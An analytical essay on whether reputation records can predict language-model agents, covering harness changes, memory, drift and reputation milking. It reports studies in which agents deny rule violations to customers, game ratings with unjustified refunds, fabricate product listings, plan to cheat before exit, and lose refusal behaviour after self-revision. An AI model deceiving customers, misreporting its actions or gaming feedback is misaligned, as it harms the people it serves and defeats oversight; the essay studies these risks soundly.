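Behaviour seems to depend less on the harness than competence does, at least when models only answer questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that models gave safe answers 75.9 per cent of the time without a harness, compared with 75.1 and 75.0 per cent in two common kinds of harness. The rate fell to 68.6 per cent in a third kind, which splits the input into parts and combines the results.

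Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four models as agents in a simulated bank with a long rulebook, where they could issue refunds, transfer money and cancel loans. Each model handled the same 156 cases in five harnesses. The table shows how often two of the models did everything the rules required and nothing they prohibited.

| Harness | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
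|---|---|---|
| Software looks up the facts first | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Model calls tools one at a time, with the full rulebook | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Same, but the model must search for the rules | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| Same as the second, plus a long customer history | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| Same as the second, plus a copy of the model that checks each action | 93.6% | 89.7% |

Qwen ranked first of the four models with the checker and last when it had to search for the rules. DeepSeek hardly changed, and its developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), also describes its performance on coding tasks as steady across harnesses. Huyut tested whether harness effects differ between models, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07), so the contrast between Qwen and DeepSeek is only suggestive.

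The agents' messages could also hide mistakes. In an exploratory analysis, Huyut found that in 26 per cent of rule violations, the agent sent the customer a message denying what it had just done. A buyer who judged the interaction by that message alone would record a success.

### How long does a score take to catch up?

Suppose an agent has 200 successes and no failures, and then an update makes it fail half the time. After 20 more interactions, 10 of them failures, the plain beta score is still 211/222, or 0.95, although the true success rate is now 0.50. The next table shows the expected score with and without forgetting.

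| Dealings since the change | No forgetting | Forgetting factor 0.99 | Forgetting factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

With a factor of 0.9, the score adjusts much faster because, after 20 dealings, the 200 old successes together count for only about 1.2 observations. Its drawbacks are the ceiling of about 0.92 explained earlier and a strong reaction to bad luck. Two failures in a row would lower an unchanged agent's score from 0.92 to 0.76, which is about the altered agent's score after five dealings. An agent that steadily fails 5 per cent of the time has a 38 per cent chance of failing twice in a row at some point in 200 dealings.

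Smaller changes are harder to spot. When Qwen was run without its checker and had to search for the rules, its failure rate in Huyut's bank rose from 6.4 to 17.9 per cent. At those rates, a buyer would see ten dealings in a row without a failure 52 per cent of the time before the change and still 14 per cent of the time after it.

A forgetting factor can't help if the laptop order is the first after the change, because the record contains nothing from the altered agent. The buyer would have to learn of the change some other way, and could then start a new record or decide how far the old one still applies.

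### When is an altered agent still the same agent?

For prediction, an altered agent is the same agent to the extent that its behaviour carries over, which can differ from task to task. When the models in Huyut's bank had to search for the rules, they still checked customers' identities correctly every time. They also kept making mistakes about the deadline for cancelling a loan, because no harness fixed their trouble counting days. But their success rate with customers in financial difficulty fell from 100 to 84 per cent. An old record would still have predicted their performance well on identity checks and loan deadlines, but not with customers in difficulty.

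Zhao and colleagues could still detect the habits they had identified after subtracting the average effects of task and harness, so a record may still be of some use after the harness changes. It probably applies less well after a change of model. Zhao and colleagues found that newer generations used less of the cooperative and energetic language typical of older ones.

A buyer could put a number on this by estimating the probability *c* that a change left the relevant behaviour alone:

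expected success rate = *c* × old estimate + (1 − *c*) × estimate for an unknown agent

The forty clean orders gave an estimate of 0.976, and the beta formula gives 0.5 for an unknown agent. If *c* is 0.9, the weighted average of the two is 0.93. Even an endless run of successes before the change would raise this only to 0.95, so the buyer would gain more from finding out what the supplier changed than from seeing another thousand old orders.

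The objection is that an outsider can't measure *c*. Hu and colleagues accept that reputation could work if behaviour changed only within limits, but argue that nothing guarantees this for language-model agents. The available tests don't solve the buyer's problem. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues needed token probabilities, but only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on a large model marketplace provided them. Kaplan's method can detect shifts of a few percentage points, but it involves asking a model hundreds of questions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that even a model provider's direct customers have no access to the weights or the servers, and the buyer is one step further from the provider.

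The supplier can estimate *c* much more easily. It could replay a few hundred old orders, as the previous section suggested, but through both versions of its agent, and count how often the results differ. The estimate would be reasonable for orders of the same kind, but the buyer would have to trust the supplier to report it accurately.

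## Does memory of past dealings make an agent easier or harder to predict?

A supplier's agent can act differently next month even if its model, prompt and tools stay the same, because its memory grows with every order. When the laptop order arrives, the agent may have notes on all forty earlier orders and on other customers' orders.

Memory can steady an agent's behaviour. An agent that remembers a customer can return good treatment, and it has a good record that cheating could spoil. But memory also lets each order affect the next, and the forty outcomes then violate the beta formula's assumption that they are repeated draws from one distribution.

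### Where an agent keeps its memory

An agent's memory may be just the text of the current conversation, or it may include notes that the harness saves and retrieves later. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides long-term memory into facts about the world, rules for doing things, and records of particular tasks. The supplier's agent might store the fact that the courier doesn't work on Sundays, the rule that large orders need a purchase number, and a record that order 17 went to the wrong floor.

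An operator or developer can also train the model on past interactions, which changes its weights. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes hybrid systems that collect experience as readable text and periodically train the model on it.

| Form of memory | Does it outlast the session? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | Only if the harness saves it | Both parties add to it, and the harness can shorten it |
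| Stored notes and records | Yes, until someone deletes them | The operator, and often the agent itself |
| Weights | Yes | Whoever can train the model, usually its developer |

The buyer can't read or edit the supplier's stored notes, but its own messages may end up in them. Outsiders can sometimes plant false records the same way.

### An agent that copies its last outcome

An agent might handle its first order well with probability 0.9, save the outcome and repeat it on every later order. Out of 100 such agents, about 90 would never fail and the rest would always fail. A buyer could predict every later order from the first, so observing the next thirty-nine would not improve the prediction.

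A more realistic agent copies only some of the time. On each order, it has a 0.8 probability of repeating the last stored outcome. Otherwise it handles the order afresh and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Its chance of success is:

after a success: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98

after a failure: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

In the long run it still succeeds on 90 per cent of orders. The table compares its true chance of success on the next order with two versions of the beta score.

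| Record so far | True chance | Score without forgetting | Score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 successes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 40 successes, then a failure | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 40 successes, a failure, then a success | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Both scores are far too high after the failure. A buyer who looked only at the last order would predict this agent better than either formula.

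A long record without failures is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. This agent has a 41 per cent chance of succeeding on all of its first forty orders, compared with 1.5 per cent for an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of orders independently. Forty of its orders provide only about as much evidence of its long-run success rate as five independent orders would.

The example assumes that the buyer sees every order. If the agent handles ten orders from other customers between two of the buyer's, its chance of success on the buyer's next order is 0.91 if the buyer's last order succeeded and 0.82 if it failed. The buyer's record is then much less useful for predicting the next order, and any failure may have started with another customer's order. Memory makes this agent easy for the supplier to predict, because the supplier can look up the last outcome, but harder for the buyer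 to predict.

### Short and long histories in repeated games

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how cooperation changes with the number of past rounds an agent can see, from 0 to 80. Copies of seven open models played four games for up to 500 rounds. The agents knew there was a high chance, such as 99 per cent, of another round with the same partners.

A little memory made the models much easier to predict. Without any history, the seven models' cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 3 to 82 per cent. With one visible round, all seven cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time. This makes sense, because an agent can't reward or punish a move it can't see.

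Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time with two visible rounds and 21 per cent with 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of that game when it could see any history. But in a game about contributing to a shared fund, its cooperation rate fell from 75 per cent with two visible rounds to 4 per cent with 80. A buyer therefore couldn't assume that an agent unaffected by a long history in one kind of dealing would be unaffected in another.

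Liu and colleagues suggest that a defection and the retaliation for it stay visible in the record for many rounds and encourage more defection. Early accidents can therefore decide how a whole game goes. In the traveller's dilemma, where each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's claim, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34 per cent cooperation with 40 past rounds visible. The standard deviation across three runs was 47 percentage points, so at least one run must have been mostly cooperative and another hardly cooperative at all. Someone who had watched fifty rounds of one run could probably have predicted the next round, but not how a new run would turn out.

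Agents that can see past rounds don't always reciprocate. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that small models without step-by-step reasoning often kept cooperating with partners who exploited them, while reasoning models tended to pursue short-term gains. A brief reminder to consider the total payoff across all rounds made several of the reasoning models reciprocate more.

What an agent records may matter as much as how far back its memory goes. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 GPT-4o mini agents a reputation system. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner and of itself, with a score from −1 to 1. It could also pass on gossip and choose whom to deal with again. The table shows cooperation in the last five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, averaged over five runs.

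| System | Cooperation | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments and gossip | 93% | 4 points |
| Assessments only | 90% | 4 points |
| Gossip only | 46% | 21 points |
| Neither | 9% | 7 points |

Written assessments made the group more cooperative, and its behaviour varied much less between runs than with gossip alone. The agents without assessments also had a memory of past events, so memory alone wasn't enough to produce these effects. Some of the improvement may have come from agents avoiding bad partners rather than behaving better. Hu and colleagues object that the system worked because the experiment kept identities and configurations stable and excluded manipulation. Their objection limits where the result applies, but the experiment is still evidence that memory can make behaviour more consistent under those conditions.

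### Agents that repeat what they retrieve

Many agents search their memory for similar past tasks and use them as examples. Xiong and colleagues studied three such agents. One answered questions about medical records, one planned short driving paths and one identified network attacks. They found that the more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this "experience-following".

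Reusing a stored output works well if the output was right. If it was wrong, the agent may copy the mistake and save the result, which makes the same mistake more likely next time. The next table shows how often each agent succeeded under four rules for saving new records.

| What the agent saves | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
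| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. The strict check worked best for all three agents. Deleting saved records that had repeatedly led to poor results raised the success rate further, to 42.7 per cent on the medical records task and 67.7 per cent on network attacks. But when a language model was the judge, the same kind of deletion reduced success on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, so a supplier can't simply rely on another model's judgement when deleting records.

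If the supplier's agent works like this, forty successful paper orders make the next paper order more likely to go well. They may barely improve the chances of the laptop order going well, and may even reduce them if the agent retrieves a paper order and copies a step that doesn't suit a $40,000 purchase.

Some agents also save general lessons from their records, such as "always choose the cheapest courier". In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue that a bad lesson can return after someone deletes it, because the agent's records still include actions based on that lesson and the agent can draw it from them again.

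In all four comparisons, agents that wrote a lesson for one task and then discarded it did better than agents that kept their lessons. On simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time when it discarded lessons and 26.7 per cent when it kept them. The rates for Qwen3-Coder-Next were closer, at 96.0 and 92.7 per cent respectively.

The evidence that bad lessons lead to more bad lessons is weaker. Lessons that followed from apparently harmful ones were more often harmful themselves, by up to 55 percentage points, but Wang and colleagues note that difficult tasks could explain both. In a separate test on 30 tasks, deliberately wrong lessons lowered the success rate only from 23 to 20 per cent, or about one task, while useful lessons raised it to 40 per cent.

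### Gradual and sudden drift

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, followed agents that changed themselves through use. In one simulation, a customer-service agent dealt with 100 customers in turn and stored their ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

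This was one simulated deployment, so the exact round means little, but it shows that an agent's behaviour can change without warning after a long good record. Nobody had changed the model or the prompt, and a trust score based on the first fifty customers would have been high and apparently well supported.

Memory also had a large effect in a more controlled test. Shao and colleagues gave seven models stored experiences in which an action that could harm a customer or the company had earned good feedback. The models chose such actions in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, but never without the memories. Telling them to treat the memories as references and decide for themselves reduced the rate to 51.4 per cent. The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the figures don't show how often real use would produce similar memories.

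An agent's conduct can also worsen in areas unrelated to what it has been learning. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming problems. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. Another agent revised its own workflow to get better at programming, and its refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The final workflow looked harmless because it only made three attempts and combined them, but the combining step often favoured the most detailed answer, even when that answer was more dangerous.

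Small Qwen models' safety scores declined steadily over 200 training steps when the models trained on problems they had generated themselves. Models can also drift during conversations. Hu and colleagues cite research in which models gradually moved away from their assigned characters during ordinary use.

### Reputation in repeated games of Avalon

An agent can also remember another agent's behaviour accurately and still predict it badly. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had GPT-5.1 agents play 188 games of *The Resistance: Avalon*. In the five-player version, three good players try to complete missions and two evil players secretly try to stop them. The players argue about whom to send on each mission and then vote. Good players on a mission must help it succeed, while evil players can help or sabotage it. Roles are randomly reassigned every game.

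In most of the games, the agents had memories of earlier ones. After each game they learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another, which they saw in later games.

In a series of 50 games with the same five players, the notes affected which players were trusted. In the last 30 games, the two players who had received the most praise got 46 per cent more places on missions than the two who had received the least. All five players ran on the same model and the roles were random, so a player's reputation did not predict whether it would be evil in the next game. One agent, Bob, warned another that relying on past games "can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn an evil role.

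Descriptions of a player also depended on its role. The other players called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which Bob was good, and never after games in which Bob was evil. They already knew the roles when they wrote the descriptions, so hindsight may explain much of the difference.

Good conduct early in a game was weak evidence that a player had a good role. Evil players using medium or high reasoning effort let early missions succeed before sabotaging a later one in 9 of 12 games (75 per cent), compared with about 36 per cent of games at low effort. In a separate comparison, the evil side won 40 of 60 games when the agents had memories and 48 of 60 when they didn't, but this difference could be due to chance.

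Notes on past orders won't reveal a change in the supplier's instructions, which are like a role in this game.

### Does a penalty last?

If the supplier's agent sends the wrong goods, the buyer can withhold payment, complain or leave a bad rating. Hu and colleagues argue that such penalties can't reform a language-model agent. Its weights stay fixed during use, so the penalty reaches the model only as text, and the operator can delete that text or start a fresh copy. They imagine a "virtual jail", in which an agent's context includes a statement that it has been punished. The agent may apologise and promise to do better, but resetting the context erases anything it learned from the punishment.

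Stored text can change an agent's behaviour for as long as the agent uses it. Liu and colleagues tested this by editing the history in a trust game. The models could see 80 past rounds, and the researchers replaced all but the latest two with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, although the history was just as long. The refund agent also changed its behaviour after a single high rating, and a recorded penalty could plausibly work in the same way.

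The same experiments support Hu and colleagues' point about resets. When the models in the trust game could see no history, they cooperated at most 15 per cent of the time, whatever had happened in earlier rounds. A penalty that works through stored text stops working without that text, and the supplier controls the text. The supplier has a good reason to keep a note such as "check the floor number for this customer", which prevents a costly mistake, but less reason to keep a warning that discourages its agent from making profitable but misleading promises.

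The buyer can partly get around a reset by keeping its own record and repeating the relevant part in each order: "Your last delivery was incomplete, so we will pay after we have checked the goods." This puts the penalty back into the agent's context even if the supplier has deleted its notes. The buyer can also stop ordering, which protects it whether or not the agent learns anything. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, agents with poor reputations lost partners this way.

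Training can change an agent's behaviour in ways that persist after its memory is reset. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the shared-fund game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation then rose in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. But a model that kept training on its daily work would keep changing, and Hu and colleagues argue that this would make the effects of penalties last longer but its behaviour less stable.

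## Can an agent or its operator earn a good record and then exploit it?

The refund agent in the previous section drifted into bad behaviour that nobody had planned. In reputation milking, a seller deliberately builds a good record through honest dealings until it is worth exploiting, then profits from it by cheating.

A supplier can make money while building a good record. If it earns 5 per cent on each order, forty honest orders of $100 bring in $200 of profit. Because of that record, the buyer may then agree to pay $40,000 in advance, which the supplier can keep without delivering the goods.

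### How planned cheating defeats trust scores

Researchers have usually tested trust models against sellers that cheat at random. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested several models against sellers that plan. They describe these methods, among others:

- value imbalance, which means being honest on small sales and cheating on large ones
- reputation lag, which means cheating repeatedly before the first victims find out and leave ratings
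- exit, which means cheating just before leaving the market, when a good name has no further use
- re-entry, which means abandoning a damaged name and returning under a new one. Such (2013), in *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*, notes that other researchers call this whitewashing.
- initial window, which means cheating buyers who have not yet found sellers they can trust.

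The simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used a planned method. Buyers learned whether a sale was honest only after 14 days. An honest seller kept 25 per cent of the price as profit, while a cheat shipped nothing and kept the full price.

The table shows the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's. A figure above 100 means cheating was more profitable than honesty. In Tran and Cohen's "own experience" model, buyers learn only from their own purchases. In Basic Trunits, a seller needs trust units in proportion to the value of a sale and loses them by cheating.

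| Method | Own experience | Beta Reputation System | TRAVOS | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating at random | 122 | 63 | 58 | 0 |
| Honest on small sales, cheating on large ones | 146 | 126 | 225 | 35 |
| Honest for 45 days, cheating for 15, then a new name | 139 | 59 | 74 | 101 |
| Always cheating and changing names | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 292 |

The Beta Reputation System and TRAVOS made random cheating unprofitable, but sellers who cheated only on large sales still profited under both. TRAVOS did worse, partly because buyers who rely on their own experience miss other buyers' warnings that a seller has started to cheat. A firm that relies entirely on its own forty orders would miss such warnings too.

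The 5,573 figure exaggerates the danger to that firm. The simulated market had 1,000 products, and honest sellers constantly came and went, so buyers seldom gained much experience with any of them. A firm that already knows a supplier can avoid strangers altogether. Two-thirds of the simulated sellers were dishonest, a far higher share than in most real markets. Kerr and Cohen report only one run for each combination, although they say the results varied little between runs.

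A dishonest seller doesn't need to know which trust model buyers use, because it can open several accounts, try a different method with each and stop using the ones that fail. Sellers who did this earned 288 per cent of an honest seller's profit under the Beta Reputation System and 613 per cent under TRAVOS.

### One large theft after 98 honest trades

Suppose a seller completes 98 honest trades worth 1 each and then steals a payment of 100. The ordinary beta score counts 98 successes and one failure, so it is 99/101, or 0.98. If each trade counts in proportion to its value, the score is 99/200, or about 0.50. The next table adds a forgetting factor of 0.9 and shows the effect of another 60 honest trades worth 1 each.

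| Scoring rule | Just before the theft | Just after it | After 60 more honest trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trades count equally | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Trades count by value | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Equal, with forgetting | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| By value, with forgetting | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Value weighting makes the theft show in the score afterwards, but it gives no warning here, because the weighted score just before the theft is as high as the unweighted one. It gives a warning only if the buyer weights past trades by their value relative to the upcoming trade. The 98 small trades then count as 0.98 of an observation in total, which gives a score of 0.66. The same method gave 0.52 for the laptop order.

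Even that precaution can't stop a seller that builds a good record before cheating. After 19 honest trades worth 100 each, the score for another trade of that size is 0.95, and the seller can steal the twentieth payment. Value weighting doesn't help with reputation lag either. If the buyer pays for three large orders before the first is due, the seller can keep all three payments before its score changes. A seller can also raise its score from 0.495 to 0.5 after the theft by changing its name, because new sellers start at 0.5. In the simulation, Basic Trunits resisted value imbalance because it takes account of value, but sellers that kept changing names still made almost three times as much profit as honest sellers.

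One drawback of forgetting is that the thief can recover its score sooner, because the theft counts for less as new trades come in. Under value weighting without forgetting, the thief would need 810 more honest trades worth 1 each to return to a score of 0.90. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it would need about 58.

A seller can exploit this repeatedly. In an on-off attack, a participant alternates between good and bad behaviour to stay trusted. *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* describes this attack in networks of small sensors, where an attacker may capture some of the devices. In the trading example, a seller might steal one payment after every 20 honest trades. If all trades count equally and the forgetting factor is 0.9, the seller's score would move between 0.82 and 0.91 indefinitely, while a perfectly honest seller would have 0.92.

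One remedy is to forget bad behaviour more slowly than good. The scheme in the sensor-network paper is similar, since it counts a device's past misbehaviour against its trust value. But an honest agent whose stock database occasionally breaks down for a week also has good and bad spells, and a harsh rule would penalise it for years. The scheme in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (Chae, DiPippo and Sun, 2015) is therefore designed to distinguish temporary errors from disguised malice when deciding whether trust should recover. A buyer could do this roughly by checking the prices of the failed orders, because a thief's failures would mostly be on expensive orders, while database faults should affect orders at any price.

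### What free new names cost everyone else

If cheats can discard a bad record by changing their names, honest newcomers suffer too, because nobody can tell them apart from the renamed cheats. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much harm this must cause.

In their model, players meet at random in each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the moves made under each name, but a player can take a new name at any time without paying. In each round a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

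If names are permanent, players can keep up almost complete cooperation by defecting against anyone who cheated in the previous round. If players can freely change names, a cheat can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players can still discourage cheating if newcomers have to cooperate even though established players sometimes defect against them. Changing names is then unattractive, because the player has to go through this treatment again.

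Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better than this. The average payoff per round is:

1 − α / (2 − α)

The payoff would be 1 with permanent names. It is about 0.95 if players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), and about 0.86 if they stay for four.

The proof assumes a large population in which players occasionally make mistakes. Without mistakes, players could trust all newcomers and stop trusting them only after somebody defected. With mistakes, somebody in a large population defects by accident in almost every round, so players following this rule would hardly ever trust newcomers.

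Hu and colleagues cite this result as showing that costly identity is "formally necessary" for reputation to work. That is true in a limited sense, because the dues make a new name costly. But under the theorem, most of the cooperation survives even when names are free. The loss is about 5 per cent when players stay for ten rounds, and it would be larger in a market where operators create agents for short jobs and then delete them.

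A market could charge an entry fee for each name instead of relying on dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude poor but honest participants. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person one anonymous name per market and never a second. For language-model agents, the intermediary would have to give the name to the operator rather than the agent, since an operator can create another agent at any time.

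### Keeping the name and changing the agent

Unlike the cheats in that model, who change their names but remain the same players, the operator of a language-model agent can keep the agent's name and change its configuration. The operator could process forty small orders with a careful model and an instruction to keep every promise, then change the instruction before the laptop order arrives. The forty results would be an accurate record of a configuration the agent no longer uses.

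Human traders can do something similar by selling a business along with its good name. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which skilled traders sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes names less informative but not worthless. Changing a prompt is much easier than selling a business, and customers are less likely to hear about a prompt change.

A deceptive swap is also harder to allow for than an honest update. The timing of a provider's update is unrelated to what the buyer orders next, so the buyer can estimate how often updates change behaviour and adjust the agent's score. A dishonest operator makes the swap just when the buyer is about to pay the most, so even if ordinary updates have a 90 per cent chance of leaving behaviour unchanged, the buyer can't rely on that figure for that order.

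The operator might not have to change anything over time. It could write a rule into the harness that sends orders below $10,000 to one prompt and larger orders to another. Someone who compared the agent's software in January and June would find no difference, and every small order would still go well.

Hu and colleagues point out that agents are also easy to copy and throw away, and warn of reputation laundering "at machine speed". A copy of the supplier's agent would have the original's notes on the forty orders. It could seem like a familiar trading partner by mentioning the parcel that went to the wrong floor, while following different instructions.

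Copies can also crowd out competitors. If one honest seller has a single account and another seller has nine, a buyer choosing at random among equally rated accounts picks the second seller 90 per cent of the time. Kerr and Cohen call this proliferation. In their simulation, sellers who did this delivered everything they sold and made about three times the profit of ordinary honest sellers under the Beta Reputation System and TRAVOS.

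Speed matters less when the buyer relies on its own record. An operator that controls both sides of a trade could complete 98 tiny sales in a few minutes and rate itself highly each time, but those sales wouldn't appear among the buyer's forty orders. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that no useful reputation score can resist forged identities if it treats every participant alike. The proof doesn't apply here because the buyer gives its own experience special weight. Speed still helps a cheat that exploits reputation lag, because an agent can accept thousands of advance payments before the first delivery is late.

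### GPT-4o sellers in a simulated market

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested what language-model sellers actually do when they can exploit a reputation system. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The researchers repeated the market five times.

A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. Sellers could advertise a low-quality product as high-quality and earn $6, instead of the $4 from an honest high-quality sale. The buyer found out after paying and could leave a bad rating. Sellers were instructed that their sole objective was to maximise their own total profit.

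In each round, the researchers also interviewed every seller about a situation in which it could exploit its reputation. The answers didn't go into the sellers' memories.

| Situation in the interview | Share choosing the exploitative answer | What that answer was |
|---|---|---|
| Final round, after which reputations disappear | 100% | Switch to low quality |
| Many bad reviews, and a chance to start again | 63% | Take a new identity |
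| Start of the market, with no ratings yet | 43% | Sell low quality while buyers know nothing |
| Need for a high reputation | 23% | Cut prices to gain one quickly, perhaps to exploit it later |
| Ratings that appear late | 16% | Act dishonestly until they do |

These are stated intentions, and some questions measured them poorly. The final round was hypothetical, and the answer about it did not mention advertising low quality as high. The researchers classed the question about price cuts as a test of value imbalance, but sellers in this market couldn't set prices, and the question didn't ask about cheating on a large sale after honest small ones. The 23 per cent is therefore weak evidence about the laptop case.

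The sellers' actions were less extreme than their interview answers. In a comparison of two market designs, sellers in the market with reputation alone made an average of 45.8 deceptive sales per run out of 357, or about 13 per cent. The number varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21.5. Separate figures, published with the interviews, show 131.6 falsely advertised products per run, or 26 per cent of listings. The sellers also took new identities in 10.6 of 100 decisions per run, although 63 per cent of their interview answers favoured doing so.

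Even 26 per cent is low given the incentives. Every listed product sold, so bad ratings did not reduce sellers' profits. Lei and colleagues show in an appendix that a seller interested only in profit would have deceived buyers on every sale from the first round. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o sellers sometimes cheat without being told to, but they also passed up most of the profit from cheating. Their written reasoning mentioned deception more often in rounds eight to ten, which does fit cheating before exit.

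### What a staked guarantee changes

In the other market design, a seller could attach a guarantee to a product and stake $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1. If the claim was false, the seller lost its stake, which turned a $6 profit into a $2 loss.

If buyers challenge false claims with probability *p*, the expected profit from a false claim backed by a guarantee is 6 − 8*p* dollars. An honest sale earns $4, so lying is less profitable whenever buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

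Deceptive sales fell to 14.0 out of 462 per run, or about 3 per cent. Some probably remained because guarantees were optional and products also sold without them, so a seller could still lie without offering a guarantee and keep the $6.

Lei and colleagues also told some sellers about rising fees, a debt crisis or a price war. With guarantees, deceptive sales averaged 0.0 per run under rising fees and 1.0 in the debt crisis. In the price war, they averaged 8.0 with guarantees and 9.8 with reputation alone, but with five runs that difference could easily be chance. Oddly, all the markets under pressure had less deception than the original reputation-only market. The markets under pressure also let sellers exchange messages, so the pressure itself may not be the reason.

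The same calculation gives the stake needed for the laptop order. A supplier that keeps the advance payment gains $40,000, while an honest one earns $2,000 at a 5 per cent margin. The stake must be more than $38,000 if a supplier that steals always loses it, and more than $76,000 if it is lost only half the time. Few suppliers would lock up that much money for a $2,000 profit, so holding the payment in escrow may be easier to negotiate.

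### Human sellers before they leave

When asked, every GPT-4o seller planned to lower its quality in a final round. eBay records show a milder version of this in people. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) found in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average.

This doesn't prove that the sellers were exploiting their reputations. A seller whose business is failing may send goods late because it is short of money or staff, then leave for the same reason. Sellers with lower reputations were also more likely to leave, so complaints may have caused some of them to leave.

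A damaged reputation may lead to worse service. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5 per cent to shrinking by 8 per cent, and later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first. In an earlier version of the study, Cabral and Hortacsu explain this with a model in which a seller puts in less effort after its reputation falls, because it has less to protect. They also suggest that better sellers sometimes "buy" a reputation by collecting good feedback on purchases before they start selling.

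The eBay figures come from real sales, while the GPT-4o sellers were answering a question about an imaginary last round. Human sellers also seldom know exactly when they will stop selling. The instructions for a supplier's agent normally don't mention a last round either, but its operator may know that the business is about to close.

### The agent's strategy and the operator's

To plan this kind of cheating itself, an agent needs a profit target, a memory of earlier rounds and a known number of rounds to play. The GPT-4o sellers had all three. An agent that starts fresh with each order and is told to fill it correctly has none of them.

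A record can look like a deliberate on-off attack even when the agent isn't planning anything. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had competing language-model merchants write product listings. Even when instructed to be honest, the merchants had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 per cent under competitive pressure. Lowering a merchant's reputation score after complaints barely changed this by itself. Merchants fabricated much less when the software followed each drop in their score with an instruction to reconsider what might have caused it.

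Once the score recovered, the notes stopped and the merchants began inventing product features again. To an outside observer, this would look like a seller that behaves well until buyers trust it. When the software kept the note in memory for the rest of the run, fabrication rates steadied at about 20 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and 16 per cent for Gemma 3 27B.

An operator can exploit a good record without any dishonesty from the model, so even the best tests of the model's honesty can't rule this out. A supplier could use a model that has never lied in any test, then replace it before the laptop order. It could also keep the model and enter a false figure in the stock database. The agent would then tell the buyer that the laptops were available, accurately reporting what its tools returned.

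Conversely, an honest operator may use an agent that deceives customers to meet a sales target. The buyer is in a better position in this case, because the operator has a reason to correct the agent and refund the money once it learns of the deception.

Whether an operator has that reason depends on how much its reputation is worth. Suppose the supplier expects the buyer to go back to $100 orders after the laptops. At a 5 per cent margin and with the same 90 per cent discounting as in the earlier example, all those future orders are worth $45 to the supplier today, far less than the $38,000 it would gain from theft. If 1,000 similar customers would also leave after hearing of the theft, the supplier would lose $45,000 and do better by delivering. One customer's private record is therefore a very weak deterrent, and even the threat of losing all 1,000 customers fails to deter theft if the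 supplier can win them back under another name.

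## Is there a stable character behind the behaviour, or only personas set by context?

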